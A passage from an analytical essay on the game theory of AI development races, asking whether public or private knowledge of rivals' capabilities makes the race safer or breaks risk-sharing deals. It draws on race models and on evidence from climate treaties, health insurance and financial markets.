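Suppose two states in this model are equally capable, but one takes every precaution and the other takes none. The reckless one wins with odds of e^m to 1, where m is decisiveness. That is an 88% chance if m is 2 and 99.8% if m is 6.

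Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three conditions: neither state knows anyone's capability, including its own; each knows only its own (private knowledge); or both know both (public knowledge). They prove that knowing nothing is never riskier than private knowledge, and that in these two conditions a more decisive race is always more dangerous unless the risk is zero. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only if decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, where μ is 1.44 and η is 0.9, decisiveness must exceed about 6, a level at which recklessness all but guarantees victory over an equally capable but careful rival.

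The danger of public knowledge comes from rivals who discover that they are close. Suppose two states are exactly level and both choose safety s. If one of them shaves off a little safety, its chance of winning rises by m/4 for each unit of safety it gives up. Winning instead of losing is worth ηs to it, so the benefit is mηs/4 per unit. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if it wins, which it does half the time, so the cost is 1/2 per unit. Both states stop cutting corners when the two are equal, which gives

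s = 2/(mη),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With an enmity of 0.9, level rivals take every precaution as long as m is below about 2.2. If m is 6, they choose a safety level of only 0.37.

Solving the same equations for rivals who are further apart gives the following, with m at 6 and η at 0.9:

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
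| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 80% | 25% |
| 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 95% | 4% |

The follower is reckless throughout. The race gets safer because a leader that is far enough ahead can be careful, and because the careful state becomes more likely to win.

With private knowledge, a state can respond only to its own capability. Strong states take more care because they will probably win anyway, while weak ones take more risks. If decisiveness falls from a high level, rivals who know they are close in capability quickly become more careful, because cutting corners no longer gains them much. Rivals who don't know each other's capability respond more slowly, so public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge.

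### When the best score always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already studied the limiting case in which m is infinite and the team with the higher score always wins. They concluded that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. With two teams and an enmity of 0.9, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Range of capability (μ) | No knowledge | Private knowledge | Public knowledge |
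| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 72% | 82% | 81% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| 6 | 0% | 3% | 14% |

A larger μ means that capability matters more relative to cutting corners. With private knowledge, a reckless winner must be a weak team that beat an even weaker one, and the chance of that is proportional to 1/μ². With public knowledge, the two teams only have to be close in capability, and the chance of that is proportional to 1/μ. Public knowledge is therefore much riskier when teams can differ widely in capability.

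The second row uses the values from Emery-Xu and colleagues' illustration, and the risks there are nearly equal. In their example, then, public knowledge adds danger once decisiveness passes 6, but the added danger nearly disappears as decisiveness becomes infinite. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information is right about some races, but it is a weak reason to keep capabilities secret in general.

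No one can choose to know nothing, either. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to knowing nothing, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead to it. Developers who have since learned which methods work can't return to that ignorance.

These results make it harder to judge whether rank information does harm. News that two rivals are level is good for insurance but makes them race most recklessly, while news that one is far ahead makes the race safer but narrows the range of deals both would accept.

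A sharing deal could ease this conflict, although neither model includes one. If the winner has to share, losing is less bad, so enmity falls. If a deal cut enmity from 0.9 to 0.45 between level rivals with a decisiveness of 6, their safety would rise from 0.37 to 0.74 and the risk of disaster would fall from 63% to 26%. An announcement that stops level rivals from signing, such as news that one side is more likely to win for reasons other than capability, could therefore leave them less safe as well as uninsured.

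### Missiles, satellites and hidden bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with several historical races. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, the United States had learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. Better public information might have prevented some of the rush to build them.

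Sputnik's launch in the same year was the opposite case. The United States had put little priority on launching its own satellite quickly until the Soviets publicly showed that they were slightly ahead, and then it launched one within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match them.

These cases show that both effects are possible, but they are weak evidence for the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to illustrate it, and the missile case fits only up to 1961. The model predicts that the United States would relax once it knew it was well ahead, but the country had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

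The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension, the loser's safety matters too, as it would if both sides deployed dangerous AI. Each state then bears more of the risk that the other creates and benefits less from its own safety. If the winner's and loser's safety matter equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about capabilities choose 55% as much safety as in the original model, unless they chose maximum safety there.

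### Seeing a rival slow down

In these models each side chooses its safety level once. Real companies can watch each other and respond, which gives public information another use.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. They can avoid this risk by pacing, which means developing no faster than safety research advances.

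A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Pacing can't last when the risk from racing, suitably averaged over time, is lower than this gain. When the risk is higher, the firms may be able to keep pacing, because each expects the other to start racing if it does.

Secrecy weakens that threat. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys a new model. A firm that cheats can then build a lead before the other reacts. Pacing fails at low risk even if the delay is short, and it survives any delay if the risk is high enough. For a range of risks in between, pacing works only if the delay is short enough. Openness about internal models matters most in this range, because it can determine whether the firms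 pace or race.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about firms deciding when to stop. If the risk of disaster is high enough relative to profits, each firm wants to stop as long as its rival does. When they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other quits first.

Each firm needs to know whether its rival has slowed down, which is a different question from who is ahead. But it is hard for a firm to show a rival how fast its internal model is improving without also showing how good the model is.

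### A pact that depends on the gap

Knowing who is ahead can also help rivals find a self-enforcing deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up the pursuit of transformative AI in exchange for the leader's less advanced discoveries. Each time the leader discovers something new, it shares something older, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

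In one example, the pact holds if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it has too good a chance of winning to give up the race. If it is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear and would stop sharing. *The IAEA Solution* finds more generally that when the rewards of coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

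High stakes can help. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing in this example from 4 to 1, no gap works, because the leader no longer cares enough about winning to share anything. If ordinary AI advances are worth little, a large gap can be enough, because a laggard that is far behind may drop out even without a pact.

A public measurement of the gap between rivals could therefore make a pact possible or end one. Rivals who wrongly believe they are one discovery apart could make a pact once they learned that the gap is two, while rivals with a pact would lose it if they learned that the gap is three. Insurance is different because two risk-averse rivals can always find a split they both accept until the winner is certain, provided someone will enforce it.

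The leader shares knowledge instead of money to make the deal enforceable. Stafford and Trager find that a deal to pay the laggard to stay out of the race can fail, because the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal.

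Stafford and Trager's historical model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. According to a 1958 US intelligence estimate, several of the countries that objected to an early draft were capable of building a bomb within a decade, and the superpowers improved the offer after these objections. The treaty is a mixed precedent. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that joining it makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme, but also that civilian nuclear assistance makes weapons programmes more likely.

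For some parameter values in their model, the pact holds even without good monitoring. The laggard could do research in secret, but the extra cost and the risk of accidents outweigh the chance of winning.

### Signing before anyone understands the terms

Forethought's main objection to early deals is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. Someone might give up a claim to future resources because they can't imagine using so much, and later think of many good uses for it. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became very rich.

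The Russian sellers gave up a long-term claim for quick cash. Two evenly matched rivals who agree to split the gains do something less drastic, because each still gets half on average. A rival that signs the deal and later decides it isn't risk-averse has lost almost nothing in expectation, while one that refuses and later finds it was risk-averse has taken a terrible gamble by mistake. The objection is stronger when the odds are uneven. A side with an 80% chance of winning that signs an even split gives up 30% of the total on average, and it might later decide that it had given up far too much for safety.

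Waiting is worthwhile only if the rivals gain a lot of wisdom from it. In the log-utility model with equal bargaining, two evenly matched rivals who wait for a 90% accurate signal each lose about 8% of the value of their prospects, so they come out ahead only if better understanding makes their shares worth at least 9% more to them. If they wait for a 99% accurate signal, better understanding has to make their shares worth about 2.4 times as much.

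Forethought suggests safeguards that would let people sign deals early and limit the damage from a bad decision. A deal could cap what anyone can commit, for example at 10% of their eventual resources. It could become void if an AI model the parties agreed on later judges that the deal was already a mistake when they signed it. It could also have an expiry date, after which the parties negotiate again.

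Each safeguard gives up some insurance. The table shows what two level rivals' prospects are worth to each of them, using Forethought's payoffs:

| Terms | Log utility | Square-root utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even split, no safeguards | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Winner hands over only 10% | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Even split with a 10% chance of being void | 3,381 | 4,718 |
| Even split of half the resources, winner takes the rest | 4,330 | 4,665 |
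| No deal | 100 | 2,550 |

The capped deal looks like the best one because it keeps about 59% of the gain from an even split under either utility function, and a leader that learns its rank would accept it at higher chances of winning. With log utility, the leader would accept the capped deal until its chance of winning reached 98.5%, compared with 92.5% for an even split. With square-root utility, the limits are 86% and 70%.

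The figure for the voiding clause is optimistic because it assumes that the decision to void the deal doesn't depend on who wins. But the winner will always regret having signed. Forethought asks who would judge such cases and how they would tell an honest mistake from regret about the outcome. If the winner could get the deal voided every time, the insurance would be worthless. A ruling before anyone knew the winner would be much less harmful, since the parties could sign a better deal.

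An expiry date could also do more harm than the table suggests. The fourth row assumes that the loser can live indefinitely on its quarter of the total. If the deal instead covers half of the future by time, and the loser falls back to 1 unit when it ends, each side's prospects are worth only about 707 with log utility. Forethought adds that a stronger party will demand better terms at renewal, and that both sides may race to be strong by then, which could break up the original deal.

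The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a precedent for this kind of caution. It provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth to them. Forethought thinks the review provision may have made the treaty possible. A safeguard that removes some insurance is still worth having if nobody would sign without it.

### When a test is worth the insurance it costs

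Suppose two evenly matched rivals with log utility are about to agree to an even split of 10,000 units, and a tester offers to examine a new model first. Without the test, the model has a probability q of causing an accident that destroys a fraction L of what both sides would have had. The test is certain to prevent the accident, but it also shows which side will probably win, and the rivals can't sign until they have seen the result.

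If they refuse the test, each side's prospects are worth

5,000 × (1 − L)^q.

If they accept it, the accident can't happen, and their prospects are worth some amount V that depends on how accurately the test reveals the winner. These are the same amounts as in the earlier example with equal bargaining (4,587 for a 90% signal, for instance). The test breaks even when the two amounts are equal:

q = ln(V/5,000) / ln(1 − L).

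| How accurately the test reveals the winner | Accident destroys 10% | Destroys 50% | Destroys 90% | Destroys 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 82% | 12% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| 99% | Never | Never | 39% | 19% |
| 100% | Never | Never | Never | 85% |

Each entry is the smallest probability of an accident at which the rivals should want the test. If the test has a 90% chance of identifying the winner and would prevent the loss of half of everything, they should accept it when the accident is more than about 12% likely. If it would reveal the winner for certain, they should refuse it even to prevent a sure loss of 90% of everything, because losing all insurance would be worse for them.

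With square-root utility, the rivals fear the accident less and a 90% signal harms them more. The break-even probability for that signal rises from 12% to 36% if the accident destroys half of everything, and from 3.7% to 15% if it destroys 90%.

The calculation counts only what happens to the two rivals. An accident that destroyed half of what they had would probably hurt many other people too, and those people have no part in the insurance. Outsiders should want the test at a much lower probability of an accident than the rivals do, although they might also lose something if one side ended up with all the power.

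The rivals face this choice only if they can't sign an agreement before running the test. In that case, revealing less about rank helps. With half of everything at risk, cutting the accuracy of the signal about the winner from 90% to 75% lowers the break-even probability from 12% to 0.7%.

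## Evidence from climate treaties, health insurance and finance

Climate treaties are the closest comparison to a sharing deal between AI rivals, because states negotiate them with no court to enforce them. Economists have studied whether countries should negotiate before or after they learn who would gain most from cutting emissions. Most of this work is theoretical, and when early news does harm in the models, the cause is often different from the one Hirshleifer described. Health insurance and financial markets provide some measured evidence, but people there have courts to enforce their contracts and can often trade within a day.

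### Three countries and one treaty

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argued that similar countries are more likely to form a coalition, and that countries are more similar before they learn how pollution will affect each of them. Na and Shin concluded that better scientific information could make the world worse off.

Their model has three countries. Each pays for its own emission cuts, but all three benefit from the total. Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, writes country i's payoff as

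πᵢ = θᵢ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − xᵢ²/2,

where xᵢ is the amount country i cuts and θᵢ is its benefit from each unit that anyone cuts. Suppose the three values of θ are 1, 2 and 3, and nobody yet knows which country has which.

A country acting alone cuts by its own θ, because cutting further would lower its payoff. The members of a treaty maximise their combined payoff, so each cuts by the sum of the members' θs. If all three countries join, each cuts 6 units.

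| Country's benefit per unit (θ) | No treaty | Treaty of all three | If it alone leaves the treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 36 | 22.5 |
| Not yet known (2 on average) | 10 | 18 | 18 |

The last row shows the position of all three countries before they learn their θs, when they can sign the full treaty. Afterwards, the country with the smallest benefit would get nothing from the treaty, so it leaves. No two countries want to stay together either, so there is no treaty. The average payoff falls from 18 to about 9.7. Na and Shin found that with other values of θ, two countries may still cooperate after learning, but never all three.

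The early treaty is fragile. A country gets 18 whether it stays or leaves, so the treaty depends on countries joining when they are indifferent. Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, also point out that this kind of model can never support a treaty with more than three members. The early treaty includes everyone only because the model has three countries. Finus and Pintassilgo, in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, extended the model to any number of countries. With four or more, three countries sign if they negotiate before learning, but only two if they negotiate afterwards.

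Even without a treaty, learning their θs lowers the countries' combined payoff slightly, from 30 to 29. They cut 1, 2 and 3 units instead of 2 each. The total cut is the same, but dividing it unevenly costs more because each country's cost rises with the square of its cut.

### Paying a country to stay

The treaty fails after the news because one country gets too little from it, but the others can pay that country to stay. In the example, the full treaty is worth 54 in total. The payoffs each country could get by leaving add up to 51, so 3 units remain to share. If the countries divide these equally, the country with θ = 3 pays 12.5 units, of which 11.5 go to the country with θ = 1 and 1 goes to the country with θ = 2.

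The treaty is now more secure than before the news, when leaving was exactly as good as staying. Finus and Pintassilgo find that differences between countries can become an advantage once the countries can pay each other. With ten or more countries and well-designed payments, total payoffs are higher if countries learn their benefits before joining than if they never learn them. With four to nine countries, total payoffs are still higher if they never learn them.

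If the countries are instead unsure which of them can cut emissions cheaply, learning always helps if they can pay each other, because they can then make more of the cuts where cutting is cheapest. Finus and Pintassilgo later concluded, in *The role of uncertainty and learning for the success of international climate agreements* (2013), that the conditions under which ignorance helps are "the exception rather than the rule".

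This doesn't refute Hirshleifer, because these models assume countries are indifferent to risk and so have no use for insurance. The harm comes from weaker incentives to join. To see what insurance would add, suppose the three countries have square-root utility and make the same cuts as before.

| Agreement | What a country may end up with | What that is worth beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full treaty signed before the news, payoffs shared equally | 18 | 18 |
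| Full treaty signed after the news, with payments | 11.5, 19 or 23.5 | 17.6 |
| Full treaty signed before the news, no payments | 0, 18 or 36 | 11.7 |
| News, then no treaty | 5.5, 10 or 13.5 | 9.4 |

The Hirshleifer effect, the difference between the top two rows, is only about 0.4 units. Most of the damage comes from losing the treaty altogether, and payments made after the news can repair that.

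The third row shows that signing early isn't enough to insure anyone. If a treaty fixes the cuts but shares none of the gains, each country still bears all of its own risk. Even if the countries chose different cuts to limit that risk, their prospects would be worth less than 15. Equal sharing also gives each country a reason to stay in the early treaty. A country that left would end up with 8, 18 or 28, a gamble worth only about 17 beforehand, so it is no longer indifferent between staying and leaving.

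These payments are possible because the treaty creates value that the countries can share even after they know who gains. A deal that only divides a fixed prize has nothing left to share once the winner is certain. So even after a test has shown which AI rival leads, the leader might be able to save an agreement that prevents a disaster by paying the laggard, but such payments can't save a deal that only divides the profits.

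The number of parties matters less here than one might expect. Suppose there are only two countries, with θs of 1 and 2. Before they learn which θ is theirs, each expects 4.5 from a treaty and about 3.4 without one, so both have reason to sign. Afterwards, the country with the smaller benefit would get 1.5 from the treaty and 2.5 without it, so it refuses. The other country would gain 3.5 from the treaty, more than enough to cover the 1 unit the first would need as compensation.

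### News about how bad the damage will be

In Finus and Pintassilgo's model, news is harmless when it concerns how much every country benefits from emissions cuts rather than how the benefits differ between countries. The treaty has three members with or without the news, and better-informed members choose better cuts. This fits the earlier distinction between stakes information and rank information.

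Kolstad and Ulph, however, find that news about the stakes can do harm. In their model, identical countries each decide whether to pollute. A country that pollutes gains 1 unit, but every country, including the polluter, loses γ. The members of a treaty will stop polluting only if their number times γ is at least 1. A stable treaty has just enough members to meet this condition. If one left, the others would start polluting again, so nobody leaves.

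For example, suppose there are 20 countries and γ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The results for countries that are indifferent to risk are:

| When countries learn γ | Members of the treaty | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After they have made every decision | 4 | 20% |
| Before they join | 10 if damage is mild, 2 if severe | 14% |
| After they join but before they act | 2 | 9% |

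When damage is severe, two members are enough to make stopping worthwhile, so a third could leave without causing the others to give up. Because the treaty is smallest when it is most needed, learning γ before joining lowers the gain even though it raises the average number of members from four to six.

The last row describes countries that commit to membership before they learn how severe the damage will be. The two members stop polluting if the damage is severe and keep polluting if it is mild. Kolstad and Ulph find that a second, much larger treaty is possible if mild damage is likely enough, and that it does better than both alternatives.

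The climate treaty paper cites Hirshleifer's 1971 paper as an early example of information with negative value, but the harm in its model has nothing to do with insurance. The countries have no risk to trade, like the identical corn growers in Hirshleifer's original economy. News hurts them because it changes how easily a country can free-ride by benefiting from the others' emissions cuts without making its own.

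Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2018), in *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, added risk aversion to this model and ran 500,000 simulations with randomly chosen damages, probabilities and numbers of countries. They counted how often each order of events gave countries the highest expected utility.

| Relative risk aversion | Best never to learn | Best to learn before joining | Best to learn after joining |
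| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| 2.5 | 17% | 81% | 2% |
| 20 | 2% | 92% | 6% |

Countries that dislike risk more are keener to hear the news first, which looks like the opposite of the Hirshleifer effect. The reason is that risk aversion changes the size of the treaty. The countries cannot insure one another, because the damage is the same for all of them. While the damage is still uncertain, members who fear it will be severe keep cutting emissions even if one of them leaves. That makes leaving safer, so fewer countries join.

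Ulph and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may help explain why countries took so long to reach a substantial climate agreement. Free-riding alone could explain the delay, so the delay is weak evidence about what governments want to know before they sign.

Free-riding would be less of a problem between two AI rivals, because a two-party deal ends if either one leaves. It could return if the deal included many governments and companies, each hoping that the others would slow down.

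### Twelve regions with realistic costs

Dellink and Finus (2009), in *Uncertainty and Climate Treaties*, tested these ideas in a climate model with twelve world regions that differ in the costs and benefits of cutting emissions. They drew 20,000 sets of possible costs and benefits and worked out which treaties would be stable. They repeated this under five sets of assumptions, such as the discount rate and who benefits most. The table gives the average share of the possible welfare gains from cooperation that the regions achieved.

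| When regions learn the costs and benefits | Without payments | With payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 2.7% | 26% |
| After joining | 4.0% | 39% |
| Before joining | 1.2% | 63% |

Without payments, the regions cooperate least when they learn before joining, as Na and Shin would expect, but with payments they cooperate most when they learn first. Even without payments, learning raises total welfare because each region can choose better cuts on its own.

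The payments in this model are close to ideal, because each member gets at least what it would have by leaving and every region knows what that is. Dellink and Finus also warn that their absolute numbers are uncertain. Real governments would have to agree on the size of the payments and defend them at home. Kolstad (2003) notes in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that poorer countries might have to pay richer ones if the poor would benefit most from a climate treaty, and calls this a political non-starter. A leading AI power might find it just as hard to justify paying a losing rival.

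Fujita shows that whether a treaty holds also depends on what happens after a country leaves. If any departure cancels the whole treaty, payments can keep every country in it, whether they negotiate before or after learning. If the remaining countries would continue without the one that left, a treaty that includes all of four or more identical countries fails even if they negotiate before learning. Kolstad doubts that a threat to cancel the treaty is always believable, because the remaining countries may do better by continuing it.

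### What treaty history suggests

Kolstad describes how two scholars disagree about the effect of uncertainty on real treaties. The political scientist Oran Young suggests that states find it easier to agree while they are unsure who will gain. The economist Richard Cooper concluded from the history of treaties to control infectious diseases that countries cooperated only once they had largely resolved their uncertainty.

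Cooper and Young may both be right, because they describe different kinds of uncertainty. Cooper's governments disagreed about how diseases spread and whether a given measure would work, so they doubted that cooperation would benefit anyone. Young's governments know that an agreement is worthwhile but not how the gains will be distributed. Similarly, AI rivals may need evidence that limiting training would reduce the danger before they accept a limit, but they have good reason to agree on how to divide the gains before they know who will lead.

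Governments can also use the same uncertainty to justify opposite policies. When President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, he cited gaps in climate science as one reason. The European Commission acknowledged that uncertainties remained but argued that the evidence was already strong enough for urgent action. A government's complaint that it doesn't know enough is therefore poor evidence that more information would persuade it to sign.

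Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in an earlier version of their 2013 article, mention another way that uncertainty about who will gain can block an agreement, taken from a model of trade reform by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik. Suppose 40 of 100 voters know that a reform will gain them 5 units each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 5 and 40 will lose 3, but nobody knows who. Each of these 60 expects a small loss, so the reform fails by 60 votes to 40. If people knew in advance who would gain, it would pass by 60 votes to 40, and the net gain would be 180 units.

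The earlier proof that news shrinks the set of acceptable deals assumes that every party must agree, so it doesn't cover majority votes. Within a country, news about who gains from AI could help a government win the vote it needs to ratify a deal. The same news could still lead its rival to reject the deal.

### Genetic tests and repriced health cover

Health insurance comes closer to Hirshleifer's argument because people buy it to avoid risk. Hatchondo cites Lerman and colleagues' survey of families with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer linked to the BRCA1 gene. Of the relatives they interviewed, 57% declined a free test for the mutation, and the reasons against testing included the possibility of losing health insurance. Quaid and Morris reported similar behaviour among people offered a free test for Huntington's disease.

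People turned down information that could have helped them plan, as one would expect if they could lose their insurance because of it. But the 57% figure doesn't measure the Hirshleifer effect, since people may also refuse a test because they dread the result or don't want to alarm their children. The survey doesn't show how many would have accepted the test if their insurance had been safe.

It also matters who sees the result. If insurers see it, they can charge carriers more or refuse to cover them, so people can no longer insure against being a carrier. If only the patient sees it, carriers can buy extra cover at the ordinary price while others buy less. Insurers then have to raise the price, which drives away more low-risk customers. This is adverse selection, in which a deal breaks down because the party most willing to sign privately knows that the deal favours it. An AI company that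 tests its own unreleased model is in the patient's position.

News can destroy health insurance gradually if insurers set a new price each year. Suppose everyone in a group earns 100 units a year. Next year, 10% will develop a chronic illness that costs 50 a year to treat, and treatment for everyone else will average 5. If insurers can see who is ill and reprice, they will charge the sick 50 and the healthy 5. Everyone's bills for the year are fully covered, but nobody was insured against the higher premium that comes with becoming ill.

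If everyone paid the average cost of 9.5 instead, each person would have 90.5 left for certain. Repricing replaces this with a 90% chance of 95 and a 10% chance of 50. Beforehand, that gamble is worth as much as a certain payment of about 89.9 with square-root utility, or about 87.2 if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2. The loss is between 0.6% and 3.3% of income, although average spending on health care hasn't changed.

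A long-term contract at 9.5 would prevent this loss if people had to keep it. But a competing insurer could offer healthy members a price of 5, and they would leave. Everyone could instead pay 4.5 extra this year, before anyone falls ill, and then 5 next year whatever their health. Healthy members would then gain nothing by leaving, and the insurer would have collected enough to treat the sick.

AI rivals would struggle to copy this arrangement. In Forethought's model, each side has 10 units today, but under an even split the winner would have to hand over about 5,000, so a deposit made now would be far too small to stop the winner from leaving the agreement. Health insurers also have many customers, whose illnesses are mostly unrelated, and courts can make the insurers pay. If one year's contracts work badly, insurers can change the rules for the next, but two rivals may get only one chance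 to insure the outcome of the race.

### The day before the Fed meets

Financial markets show more directly whether people trade when they know news is coming. Since 1994, the US Federal Reserve has normally announced its interest-rate decisions on dates published in advance. In January and April 2001, it cut rates well before the next scheduled meeting. People can insure themselves against rate changes by trading contracts called interest-rate futures. Banerjee and Seccia, whose study Hatchondo describes, found unusually heavy trading in these contracts the day before scheduled meetings but not before the two surprise cuts.

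If some of the extra trading was for insurance, the surprise cuts took away people's last chance to buy it. Banerjee and Seccia conclude that this may have made people worse off. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only two surprises, and trading volume doesn't show whether people were protecting themselves or betting on the decision. They also don't weigh the lost insurance against the benefit of cutting rates sooner.

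The pattern fits Hirshleifer's view that news does little damage when people can trade before it arrives. A bank can buy protection on an exchange the day before an announcement, but a month's notice of an important AI test would help two governments only if they had nearly finished negotiating.

Public news can also encourage people to share risk when some of them know more than others. Hatchondo discusses several models in which uninformed traders hold back because they fear that better-informed ones will take advantage of them. Releasing the information reduces that fear but also removes some of the risk that people wanted to insure, so the overall effect can be positive or negative. Hatchondo thinks it is easier to justify assuming such differences in knowledge for company shares, where insiders may leak news, than for interest rates. AI capability is more like company shares, because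 each developer knows things about its own models that its rivals don't. A developer might refuse a risk-sharing deal for fear that its rival had already seen a decisive result, and a public test could then make the deal possible.

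## Secrecy, early signing and limited disclosure

If news about who is ahead destroys insurance, rivals might try to keep that news secret. Secrecy preserves the insurance only if neither rival knows who is ahead. If only one knows, the other has to ask why its rival is willing to sign, and the deal can collapse even though nothing has become public.

### A test that only one side has seen

Suppose the odds are even in the log-utility model, and the United States privately runs a test that identifies the winner with 99% accuracy. China knows about the test but not the result. The two countries then consider an even split of the 10,000 units.

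After a good result, the US has a 99% chance of winning and wants at least 9,120 units, so it refuses an even split. After a bad result, it would accept almost anything. China can therefore infer that if the US agrees to an even split, the US must have seen a bad result. That means China has a 99% chance of winning and should refuse as well. This is adverse selection, as when carriers of a disease gene buy extra health insurance.

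| What the deal gives the US | When the US would sign | Would China sign? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9,120 to 9,900 units | After either result | Yes |
| 880 to 9,120 units | Only after a bad result | No |
| 1.1 to 880 units | Only after a bad result | Yes |

The US would sign whatever the result only if it got at least 9,120 units. China would accept the remaining 880, because the US signature would then reveal nothing about the result, and an even gamble is worth only 100 units to China. The two could also agree on a split that gives the US less than 880, but the US would sign it only once it had almost certainly lost. Every split in between fails, including any that either government could call fair.

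With square-root utility, China is less desperate for a deal, which leaves even less room for one. The US then wants about 9,803 units after a good result and China wants at least 2,550, so China would reject any split that the US would sign whichever result it saw.

China might prefer the US to publish the test result. In the log-utility model, if both countries saw the result and split the surplus equally, China's prospects before the test would be worth about 2,050 units. If the test is private, China gets at most 880 units from any deal that the US would sign whatever the result.

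A less accurate private test does less harm. With logarithmic utility, the US would still accept an even split after a good result from a test that is 90% accurate, so its rival would learn nothing from its signature. With square-root utility, 75% accuracy is enough to make the US refuse an even split after a good result.

Suspicion of a secret test can also end the insurance, even if no test took place. Suppose China doesn't know whether the US has run the 99% test. With logarithmic utility, China should still sign the even split unless it puts the chance of a secret test above about 93%. With square-root utility, the threshold is about 59%. AI companies test their own models constantly, so a rival could easily be that suspicious.

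Secrets like this are hard to keep, because a side with good news wants to prove it. If the US shows China a good result, equal bargaining gives the US about 9,560 units instead of 5,000. So if China knows the US has run the test, it will treat silence as a sign of a bad result, and the private test becomes public in effect.

### How public news can repair a deal

Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem is the extreme case of the argument about suspicious offers. Suppose traders have already shared their risks as well as possible, started with the same beliefs, and all know that everyone is rational. One of them then learns something privately and offers a trade. Since the traders can't share risk any better, the offer makes sense only if the new information makes it profitable at the other trader's expense. The other trader therefore refuses, and nobody profits from the information. AI rivals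 without a sharing deal, however, still have an enormous risk to share. This gives each a reason to sign that has nothing to do with secret information, which is why they can still agree on some splits after the private test. The less the rivals fear losing, the closer they come to the theorem's result.

Public news can improve risk sharing when private information is the main obstacle to it. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2015), in *On Positive Value of Information in Risk Sharing*, study countries that insure one another against bad years. A country can leave in any year, but it then loses this insurance permanently. Each country gets a public signal and a private signal about its income next year. Insurance payments can depend on the public signal but not the private one.

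Countries having a good year are the most tempted to leave, because they are paying. To keep them all, the contract has to satisfy those whose private signal points to another good year. Suppose private signals are right 90% of the time and public ones are no better than a coin flip. A country with a good private signal then has a 90% chance of another good year. If the accuracy of public signals rises to 70%, that chance rises to about 95% for countries that also get a good public signal and falls to about 79% for those that get a bad one. The fall is larger than the rise, so the contract can collect more from those with a bad public signal than it has to give back to the others.

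If private signals were worthless, the same improvement would move a country's chance from 50% to either 70% or 30%. The two changes would be equal in size, and better public news would reduce insurance, as Hirshleifer's argument suggests. In Denderski and Stoltenberg's illustration, the two effects cancel out when private signals are right 70% of the time, and better public news helps when they are right more often than that.

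They also fit the model to data on real countries. Better public information about a country could benefit it as much as a permanent rise in consumption of up to 0.83% for developing countries and up to 0.26% for industrial ones. There is much room for improvement, since the Penn World Table, a database of national incomes, gave the data of 106 out of 109 developing countries one of its two lowest grades.

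The 70% figure wouldn't carry over to an AI race. These countries insure each other every year, and they stay in the arrangement partly because they will need insurance again. A country that has won a decisive advantage may never need its rival's help. But the more private information a developer has about its own models, the stronger the case for publishing something.

### Signing first and testing later

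Rivals can avoid the problem by signing a deal before either has run the test. If they keep the deal, a later result doesn't affect its terms, and both can use the result to make their models safer.

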